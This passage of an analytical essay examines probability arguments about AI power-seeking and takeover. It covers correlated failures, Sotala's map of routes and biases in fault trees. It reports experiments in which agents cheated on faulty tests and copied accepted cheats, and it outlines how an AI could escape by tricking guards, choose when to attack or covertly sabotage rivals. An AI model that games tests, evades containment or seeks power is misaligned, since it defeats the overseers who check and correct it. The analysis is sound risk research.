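A few developers may also be much more reckless than average, which relates to Lifland's point about the many actors who could build AI. *Summary*, a forum post condensing Carlsmith's report, notes that as more people become able to build advanced systems, the most optimistic and least cautious of them may deploy one despite clear dangers. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems each have a 0.1% chance of seeking power and the other ten each have a 9.1% chance, so the average is still 1%. Making the 90 safer systems perfectly safe would only lower the chance that at least one system seeks power from 65% to 61%.

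Having more systems doesn't answer the other part of Thorstad's complaint, which is about how much power they would seek. A hundred systems that each take slightly more computing time than they should are not equivalent to one that tries to take over the world. Cappelen and colleagues concede that AI systems might seek power but not go as far as destroying humanity to get it. The 1% in the calculation has to be the chance of catastrophic power-seeking, and evidence of milder misbehavior doesn't establish that chance.

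### Systems that fail together

The 63% also assumes that the systems are independent. Suppose instead that they all come from the same training method, which has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, each system is 50% likely to seek power, and otherwise none of them will. Each system's overall chance is still 1%, because 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. But the chance that at least one seeks power is now

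0.02 × (1 − 0.50¹⁰⁰) ≈ 2%.

Real systems would probably have both shared and separate faults. The middle rows of this table split the 1% between them:

| Source of each system's 1% chance | At least one seeks power | At least ten do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate faults only | 63% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Half separate, half shared | 40% | 1% |
| One-tenth separate, nine-tenths shared | 11% | 1.8% |
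| Shared flaw only | 2% | 2% |

If separate faults account for only a tenth of each system's risk, the chance that at least one system seeks power is more than five times what it would be with a shared flaw alone. To lower the estimate from 63% to about 2%, a critic therefore has to argue that nearly all the risk is shared. But as the last column shows, if a shared flaw did lead to power-seeking, about fifty systems would seek power at once.

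Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model trading in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four model families, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The correlation between any two systems in the shared-flaw example is about 0.5, so that much dependence is plausible. But forecasting errors are common, and many arise because a question is hard, so we can't assume that rare attempts to seek power would be as strongly correlated.

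Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so the number of companies can overstate the number of independent systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions.

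Those correlations probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Still, the effective number of independent systems is smaller than the number running. If 100 systems were copies of five independent models, and copies always behaved alike, a 1% chance per model would give a total chance of only 4.9%.

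### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Agents can also influence each other after deployment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The experiments show that one agent's misbehavior can be strongly related to another's, but they tested cheating on programming problems, so they don't measure how often AI systems would seek power.

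Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the issue or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

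Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents whose record showed a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A shared instruction had a large effect on cheating even when agents had no example to copy. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team agents who had an empty record and weren't given that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. If a developer puts such a sentence in every agent's instructions, all the agents share a cause of cheating.

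Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors. When honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions cheated, so the agents also behaved alike because they were given the same problem.

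A mixture of models might behave less uniformly. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that had been accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Misbehavior that spreads between systems affects the 100-system calculation differently than a shared flaw does. If systems start misbehaving independently and others then copy them, the chance of at least one case is the same as before, but more systems may follow. A developer who tests agents one at a time could estimate the chance of a first case correctly and still badly underestimate how many would eventually misbehave. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of what follows a first case than of how often one arises in ordinary use.

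### A low rate or a low credence

People who call the tendency to seek power weak can mean two things. One is that each system has only a small chance of acting on it, which a large number of systems can offset. The other is that the evidence for the tendency is weak, so AI systems may not have it at all. Adding systems doesn't reduce this doubt, because if the tendency doesn't exist, none of them has it.

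Let C be the claim that the tendency exists, and suppose every route to catastrophe requires C. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe given C) ≤ P(C),

because P(catastrophe given C) can't exceed 1. Suppose someone gives C a probability of 5% and thinks that, if C is true, each system independently has a 1% chance of seeking catastrophic power. The chance that at least one does so is 3.2% with 100 systems and just under 5% with 1,000. With a million systems it is still no more than 5%.

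Doubt about C has the same effect as the shared training flaw. A forecaster who gives each system a 1% chance might be certain of C and think each system has a 1% rate, which makes the total 63%. Or the forecaster might give C a 2% probability and think each system would have a 50% rate if C were true, which makes the total 2%. Anyone using the many-systems reply therefore has to explain where the 1% comes from.

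The limit applies only if every route requires C. Strong convergence doesn't meet that condition, because one unusual system could seek catastrophic power even if most others never would. A skeptic who gives strong convergence a 5% probability therefore can't conclude that the total risk is at most 5%. The limit has to come from a much weaker claim, such as that at least one deployed system would seek catastrophic power, and Thorstad's objections do less to lower the probability of that claim.

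Some routes to catastrophe may not depend on instrumental convergence in the usual sense, for example if training has made a system want power for its own sake. If C has a 5% probability and there is a 2% chance of catastrophe when C is false, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%. The extra 1.9 percentage points come from these other routes and need separate evidence.

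Having many systems also lets us test C. Suppose we think C is 50% likely to be true, and that each system has an independent 1% chance of seeking power if C is true and no chance if it is false. If 100 systems had the opportunity and none took it, the probability of C should fall to 27%. After 1,000 such systems, it should be well below 1%. The opportunities must be real, though, because good behavior by systems that know they would lose is much weaker evidence about systems that could win.

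### From one attempt to the loss of human control

A system that seeks power may fail to get it. Carlsmith and Grace both treat getting power as a separate step from seeking it. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered. Grace's version of the claim could be true because AI destroys humanity rapidly or because AI systems gradually accumulate more resources than people have.

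If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the risk from 100 systems that each had a 1% chance of making an attempt would be 9.5% instead of 63%. With 1,000 such systems, it would be 63% again. But the 10% might instead be the probability that any AI could defeat humanity at all. The attempts would then all succeed or all fail, and the total risk could never exceed 10%.

The number of systems may also change each system's incentive to seek power. Tarsney points out that with many powerful agents, as among people today, even the strongest can't expect to control everything, and seeking power usually carries great risks. A forecaster who goes from 100 systems to 10,000 therefore shouldn't assume that each still has a 1% chance of seeking power. If the rate fell to 0.01%, the chance of at least one attempt would still be 63%, but at 0.001% it would be 9.5%.

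Failed attempts would give people a warning. Suppose attempts keep coming, each succeeds with probability 10%, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that people prevent all further attempts. If R is the risk that one eventually succeeds, then

R = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × R,

so R is about 18%. If the chance of an effective response after each failure is only 20%, R is 36%. If people never respond effectively, some attempt is bound to succeed in the end. How well people respond to a failure can therefore matter more than how many systems there are.

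The incidents of 2026 give limited evidence about that response. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR asked companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Such investigations could lead to fixes, but this is only a recommendation. People might also react much more strongly to an attempt to take over than to agents breaking rules over a benchmark.

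Failed attempts to gain power may also be an unrepresentative sample. A system that can judge its own chances would wait until it expected to succeed, so the early attempts would come mostly from systems with poor judgment. Fixing whatever went wrong with those systems might not make the more patient ones safe.

Other AI systems could also help stop an attempt to take power. In the forum thread *Given one AI, why not more?*, contributors disagree about how much this would help. They discuss whether AI systems would collude against people, and whether the most powerful system, probably the first one built, would be so far ahead that the others wouldn't matter.

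If neither of those things happens, a pessimist who makes the many-systems reply can't combine the 63% chance from independence with the lack of defenders from a shared flaw. When the 100 systems are independent and one seeks power, on average about one other does too, leaving roughly 98 that could help to stop them. With the shared flaw, about half the systems would seek power at once, but the chance of this is only 2%. Both problems could occur together if misbehavior started independently and then spread, as cheating did in some of Vaid's networks, but nobody has shown that attempts to seize power would spread like this.

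Defenders can also share a weakness without sharing the attacker's goals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about using AI models to write, protect and test software, argues that security depends on these stages failing independently. It cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems in which combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

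If that pattern extends to catching power-seeking, defence by similar systems would get less reliable as the systems became more dangerous. Adding more copies of the same defender would help little, just as a third ring of the same kind did little for NASA's sealed container. Defenders trained by different methods should help more, if their mistakes really differ.

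## Sotala's map of routes and the effect of counting them differently

A reader of Greg Colbourn's 2023 essay wondered what the separate routes to disaster were. Kaj Sotala, who worked on AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, had already answered in detail. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) described many ways an AI could become dangerous, any one of which could lead to disaster.

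Sotala was answering critics who rejected one premise of the standard story and then dismissed the whole analysis. In that story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala 2018), a summary of the chapter, Sotala agrees that such a specific story has a lot of "burdensome details". In the chapter, Sotala therefore looks for other ways to reach the same kind of outcome, to see whether the risk depends on premises that critics can easily reject.

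### The choice points

Sotala doesn't list complete stories. The chapter describes five points at which events could go one way or another, with the alternatives at each:

| Choice point | Alternatives |
| --- | --- |
| How large an advantage the AI gains | Decisive, or only major |
| How capable it is when it turns against people | Anything from very low to very high |
| How it becomes capable | Takeoff of a single AI; takeoff of many AI systems together; a few crucial capabilities; gradual shift of power |
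| How it becomes free to act | Escape; voluntary release; confined but effectively in control |
| How many AI systems there are | One, or several |

A decisive advantage, a term from Bostrom, is enough to dominate the world completely. A major advantage is enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which Sotala defines as at least 10 million deaths. That is a much lower threshold than Carlsmith's, since a plague on that scale would leave most of humanity in charge of its own affairs. Sotala argues that such a catastrophe could still lead to something worse, because coordination would be harder afterwards and the next AI project might fail more badly. Adding all of Sotala's routes to Carlsmith's 5% therefore also changes which outcomes the estimate covers.

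For the point at which an AI turns against people, Sotala uses a simple rule from Carl Shulman. If P is the AI's chance of success, a rational AI attacks when

P × value of success + (1 − P) × value of failure > value of cooperating.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and continued cooperation is worth 30. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 30%. If a rival AI will probably seize control soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, so any chance above 5% is enough. A fairly weak AI could therefore attack even though it expected to lose.

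A single AI could take off in three ways. Cheap hardware might let it run thousands or millions of copies of itself, machines might design ever faster machines, or an AI might design ever more intelligent successors. In a collective takeoff, many AI systems trade and share insights mainly with each other, because people are too slow to keep up. Power might also shift gradually as companies hand over more and more decisions. An AI might also be dangerous because of one or two crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, even if it remained worse than people at other things. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war.

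An AI might become free to act by tricking its guards or exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners might also release it, perhaps for profit, for terrorism, on ethical grounds, because they are dying and desperate, or because they are confident that it is weak or well-intentioned. An AI might also gain power while still confined. If it officially only advised a company, but its advice had never been wrong, employees might be afraid to go against it.

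Sotala combines these alternatives into four example stories. One is the standard takeover, and another is a gradual takeover by systems that people keep using because they are profitable. In a third, many misaligned prototypes rebel early because each fears a stronger rival, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the last, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until it is too powerful for anyone to stop, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

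### Alternatives inside a chain

The full chapter, which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala 2024), begins by dividing the usual argument for AI risk into the claim that an AI could become capable of doing great harm and the claim that it could act on values that conflict with humanity's. Sotala maps the ways the first claim could come true and leaves the second mostly to earlier work by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum. In their fault tree, a catastrophe occurs only if an AI gains a decisive advantage and then acts unsafely, and each of these requires three conditions at the next level down.

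An AI that has become capable also has to become free to act, so Sotala's map has roughly this form:

(one source of capability or another) and (one way of becoming free or another) and (harmful values)

This is a chain of disjunctions. To see how it behaves, suppose that each of the four sources of capability has an independent 20% chance, so the chance of at least one is 59%. If a capable AI exists, suppose each of the three ways of becoming free has an independent 30% chance, which gives 66%. If it is also free, suppose there is a 20% chance that its values are harmful enough. The total is then

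0.590 × 0.657 × 0.20 = 7.8%.

With only one source and one way of becoming free, the total would be 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 1.2%. The alternatives make the estimate more than six times as high, so Sotala has a good answer to critics who attack one detail. Ruling out a single-AI takeoff altogether lowers the total only from 7.8% to 6.4%. But adding more alternatives at the first two steps could not raise the total above 20%, because every route also requires harmful values. Doubt about whether AI systems tend to seek power at all limits the many-systems reply in the same way.

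A critic of Sotala's map should therefore focus on the steps that have no alternatives. For example, halving the probability of harmful values would halve the total.

The steps aren't independent. Sotala acknowledges that the claim about values can't be fully separated from the claim about capability, because an AI's values affect how strong it has to be before attacking makes sense. An AI with goals that nobody else would promote has more reason to risk an attack. Likewise, developers who are sure that their AI is safe may help it become more capable as well as release it. A careful forecaster would give different probabilities to different combinations, which quickly becomes impractical.

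### Splitting a route in two

The number of routes on the map depends on how finely one describes them. Four sources of capability and three ways of becoming free make 12 combinations. Counting the variants that Sotala lists under these headings gives nine of each, or 81 combinations. If every combination had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs would be 11% for the short list and 56% for the long one.

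Sotala's way of counting has changed too. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage, three of which are variants of a single scenario. The 2018 chapter also has four general scenarios, but puts the three variants of single-AI takeoff under one heading. Neither way of counting is wrong. Sotala also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that some make others more likely. For example, an AI that gradually acquired power might later find a way to suddenly become much more powerful.

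A smaller example shows what goes wrong when people attach probabilities to such lists. Four independent routes at 10% each give

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

Now divide each route in two, for instance by listing escape through trickery separately from escape through hacking. If every half gets 10% again, the total becomes

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

The estimate has risen by 23 percentage points, though nothing in the world has changed. To keep each original route at 10%, its two halves need a probability of about 5.1% each (1 − √0.9) if they are independent. If the halves can't both happen, their probabilities must average 5%.

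The 34% also depends on the routes being independent. If we know only that each of the four has a 10% chance, the total could be anywhere from 10%, if the routes always occur together, to 40%, if no two can occur together. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at least the highest individual probability and at most the sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is greater. If each route is split in two and each of the eight halves is given 10%, the range widens to between 10% and 80%, so we know less about the total with the longer list.

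To narrow the range, the forecaster has to say what links the routes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers are generally careless, in which case each of the four routes has a 40% chance. Otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Every route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now

0.20 × (1 − 0.60⁴) + 0.80 × (1 − 0.975⁴) = 25%.

Each route that doesn't occur is evidence that developers are careful, so the chance of the next route, given that the earlier ones haven't occurred, falls from 10% to 7.5%, then 5.7%, then 4.6%. Forecasters who keep giving 10% are making the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky saw in Silver's forecast, where the chances for the later stages should have risen.

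The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is to overestimate the probability of each route on a long list. Each estimate may look cautious on its own, but a forecaster who won't go below 5% for any route will put the chance that at least one of 20 independent routes occurs at 64% or more, whatever the subject.

People rarely write out the whole calculation. They more often say that the case for AI risk is disjunctive and let the listener imagine a high total, which makes the mistake harder to spot than in Silver's forecast. But a long list of routes still gives the right total if each route's probability is correct, conditional on the earlier routes not having occurred.

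### Experiments on lists of causes

Psychologists have studied how dividing a list differently affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) plus a category for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each.

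Some participants got a diagram with three of the six main branches missing. They should have put the missing causes under "all other problems", and the instructions warned them that the diagram probably didn't cover everything. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, compare what they put there with the share that people who saw the full diagram gave to the same causes:

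| Who saw a shortened diagram | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and still gave "other" less than half of what they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. When the researchers split one branch into two, people considered that cause more important.

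Both sides of the AI debate can use these results. Carlsmith added only "maybe" a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises. If he neglected unlisted causes as much as the first group of students did, that allowance should be more than three times as large, and his total would be about 8% to 12% instead of 6% or 7%. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for AI, but an underestimate would support Soares. The result for the divided branch, however, suggests that listing many versions of one route makes it look more likely than it is.

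We also can't tell from the experiment which diagram led to better answers, because the "should have been" column comes from other people's estimates, which nobody checked against repair records. The full diagram might have led people to exaggerate rare problems.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) introduced in *Support Theory*, gives a general account of such effects. It assigns probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. The judged probability of A rather than B is

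support for A / (support for A + support for B),

where support is how strong the evidence for a description seems. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" tends to attract more support than "death from natural causes", though they mean the same thing.

Suppose "AI takes over" has a support of 10 for some reader and "AI does not take over" has 90, so the reader gives takeover a 10% chance. If we replace "AI takes over" with three specific routes whose combined support is 16, the estimate rises to 16/106, or 15%. If we instead replace "AI does not take over" with several ways of surviving whose combined support is 140, the estimate falls to 10/150, or 7%. Carlsmith's list of ways for things to go well could therefore have lowered his readers' estimates, even though it followed logically from the same numbers.

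Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the length of a list as a hint from the researcher. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

They also found that the summed estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help forecasters to ask in how many of 100 similar worlds each route would occur. The excess grew when the evidence fitted several hypotheses. For example, AI agents breaking into a company might seem to be evidence for escape, cyberwarfare and early rebellion, and a reader could raise all three estimates without noticing that they rest on the same incident.

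In 2005 Fox and Clemen proposed a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people start by giving every category on the list an equal probability and then don't adjust far enough. If you ask for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, there seem to be two possibilities, which suggests 1/2. If you ask which day will be hottest, there seem to be seven, which suggests 1/7.

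Fox and Clemen ran five studies. In the first two, they found this bias both for separate events and for quantities that can take any value in a range. In the next two, it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, and in the last, it appeared even among leading experts in decision analysis. They argue that psychologists' explanations of the fault-tree results, such as listed causes coming to mind more easily, can't fully account for the bias. An equal split across categories predicts the direction of the students' error. It would give 57% to the three missing branches and "other" in the full diagram, where they are four of seven categories, but only 25% to "other" in the shortened diagram, where it is one of four.

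Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such judgments as a mixture of what a person believes about the event and an equal share for each category. Suppose a forecaster whose real belief in an AI takeover is 10% gives that belief a weight of 70% and the equal split a weight of 30%. The answer then depends on the list:

| Categories on the list | Estimated chance of takeover |
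| --- | --- |
| Takeover; no takeover | 22% |
| Four exclusive kinds of takeover; no takeover | 31% |
| Takeover; four exclusive kinds of survival | 13% |

If the model were exactly right, two of these answers would be enough to recover the 10%. Going from the first list to the second raises the equal share for takeover from 50% to 80%, a rise of 30 points, and raises the estimate by 9 points. The equal split therefore has a weight of 9/30, or 30%. With the first list, it contributes 30% of 50%, or 15 points, to the estimate of 22%. The remaining 7 points are 70% of 10%. Real forecasters won't fit the model exactly, but asking them the same question with two different lists would at least show how much the list matters. Because the bias is stronger when people know little about the subject, it could be large for AI takeover.

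The errors don't always go the same way. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that estimates for a claim and its opposite sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, although support theory implies that they should add up to exactly 100%. We therefore can't correct every long list of routes by subtracting a fixed amount.

### When two routes are separate

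Engineers face the same counting problem, because they can draw different fault trees for one machine. The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* deals with this by finding the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the system down. In one of its examples, a system fails if B and D both fail, or if A, B and C all fail. The tree can show this as two branches or as a single branch that starts with B, but the minimal cut sets are BD and ABC either way.

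Both cut sets contain B, so if B has a 10% chance of failing, the system's chance of failing can't be more than 10%, however many routes the diagram seems to have. Cut sets reveal shared steps that a long list can hide, but they don't fully determine the number of routes, since an engineer can still divide D into two smaller faults.

For AI risk, it makes sense to count two routes separately if they have different causes, a remedy for one would leave the other open, and they don't share a necessary step. Few pairs will pass all three tests perfectly, but the tests are useful because failing each one calls for a different correction.

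Routes that share a cause are not independent. Slovic and colleagues mention the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The cables controlling them ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. On Sotala's map, cheap hardware, faster machines and more intelligent AI can each bring about the other two, so they are not three independent chances of takeoff. A forecaster who lists all three should estimate the second on the assumption that the first hasn't happened, and the third on the assumption that neither of the first two has.

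Remedies are often easier to judge than causes. Strong containment might stop an AI from escaping but would do nothing if its owners decided to release it, so escape and release deserve separate entries. Two ways of tricking the same guard probably don't. Sotala also notes that securing automated factories against hackers wouldn't help if AI systems legally ran the factories or could afford their services. In the LessWrong comments on *Some conceptual highlights*, Sotala adds that whether a remedy works depends heavily on the details. For example, regulation might work if many companies used early AGI to run their daily business, but only if regulators got a lot of specifics right.

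When routes share a necessary step, the forecaster should estimate that step once and multiply by it at the end. In the earlier example, harmful values had a 20% chance and the total was 7.8%. Someone who multiplied out all 12 combinations would give each a probability of 1.2%, and would get a total of 13.5% if they then treated the combinations as independent. Each 1.2% would be correct, but the total would be almost three-quarters too high.

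### Measures that make another route more likely

So far, closing one route has at worst left the others as they were, but it can also make them more likely. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines looking back after the arrival of AGI has gone very badly. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes five kinds of scenario, which can overlap:

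- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- A few people use AI to take control of a democratic country.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies.
- Many smaller problems combine into a disaster with no single cause, which he calls a "hot mess".

Only the misalignment scenario is clearly about AI systems seeking power, so counting all five as routes to the catastrophe that Carlsmith and Soares discuss would be a mistake. Barak considers the misalignment scenario less likely than he otherwise would because when today's models misbehave, they are usually still pursuing some version of the task they were given. He can't rule out that more capable models will secretly pursue their own goals.

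Some of the dangers are reasons to control AI more tightly, such as by restricting the best models to trusted users or keeping research secret. But these measures would give more power to the few people with access. Distributing AI widely protects against that but gives more people the means to misuse it.

Suppose misuse and a takeover by a small group are independent and each has a 10% chance, so the chance of at least one is 19%. Suppose also that restricting access cuts the chance of misuse to 5%. Someone who considered only misuse would think the restriction had halved the danger. But if it also raises the chance of a takeover by a small group to 16%, the total rises to about 20%. The restriction lowers the total only if the chance of such a takeover stays below about 15%.

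Barak also recommends different measures for different kinds of misuse. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so he wants to get it to defenders quickly, including small organizations that can't afford security staff. He is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons, and would restrict what models answer to allow time for better defenses, such as early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders. If routes are counted by their remedies, cyberattacks and biological attacks are two routes, although Barak lists them under one heading.

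A pause in AI development has similar trade-offs. It could give alignment research time to catch up, which Barak considers the best argument for it. But it could also protect the leading companies from competitors, and very intrusive inspections could concentrate power. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Barak still thinks a verified pause should be among the options.

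Soares's survival conditions could conflict in the same way. Two of them are that the leading organization has several years without dangerous rivals and that governments don't blunder. Giving one organization that much of a lead might require the secrecy and restriction that Barak worries about. Meeting one condition would then make another harder to meet, so the conditions would be less likely to hold together than if they were independent.

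Barak guesses that if things do go badly, it will be through a hot mess. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centers. After a terrorist attack involving AI, the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret program, each side fears the other, and one of them strikes first while it has a temporary lead. This exact sequence is very unlikely because so many things have to happen in order, but Barak's claim is about the whole category, which includes a huge number of such sequences.

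The hot mess is neither purely disjunctive nor purely conjunctive, because no single problem is enough and not all of them are necessary. Suppose there are five problems, each with an independent 30% chance, and any three together cause a disaster. The risk is then 16%, compared with 83% if any one of them were enough and 0.2% if all five were needed.

Barak recommends measures that help in most of the scenarios, including better alignment and monitoring, stronger defenses, and sharing the economic gains widely. If these measures reduced the probability of each of the five problems from 30% to 20%, the risk of at least three occurring would fall from 16% to 6%. If any one problem were enough for a disaster, the same reduction would only lower the risk of disaster from 83% to 67%.
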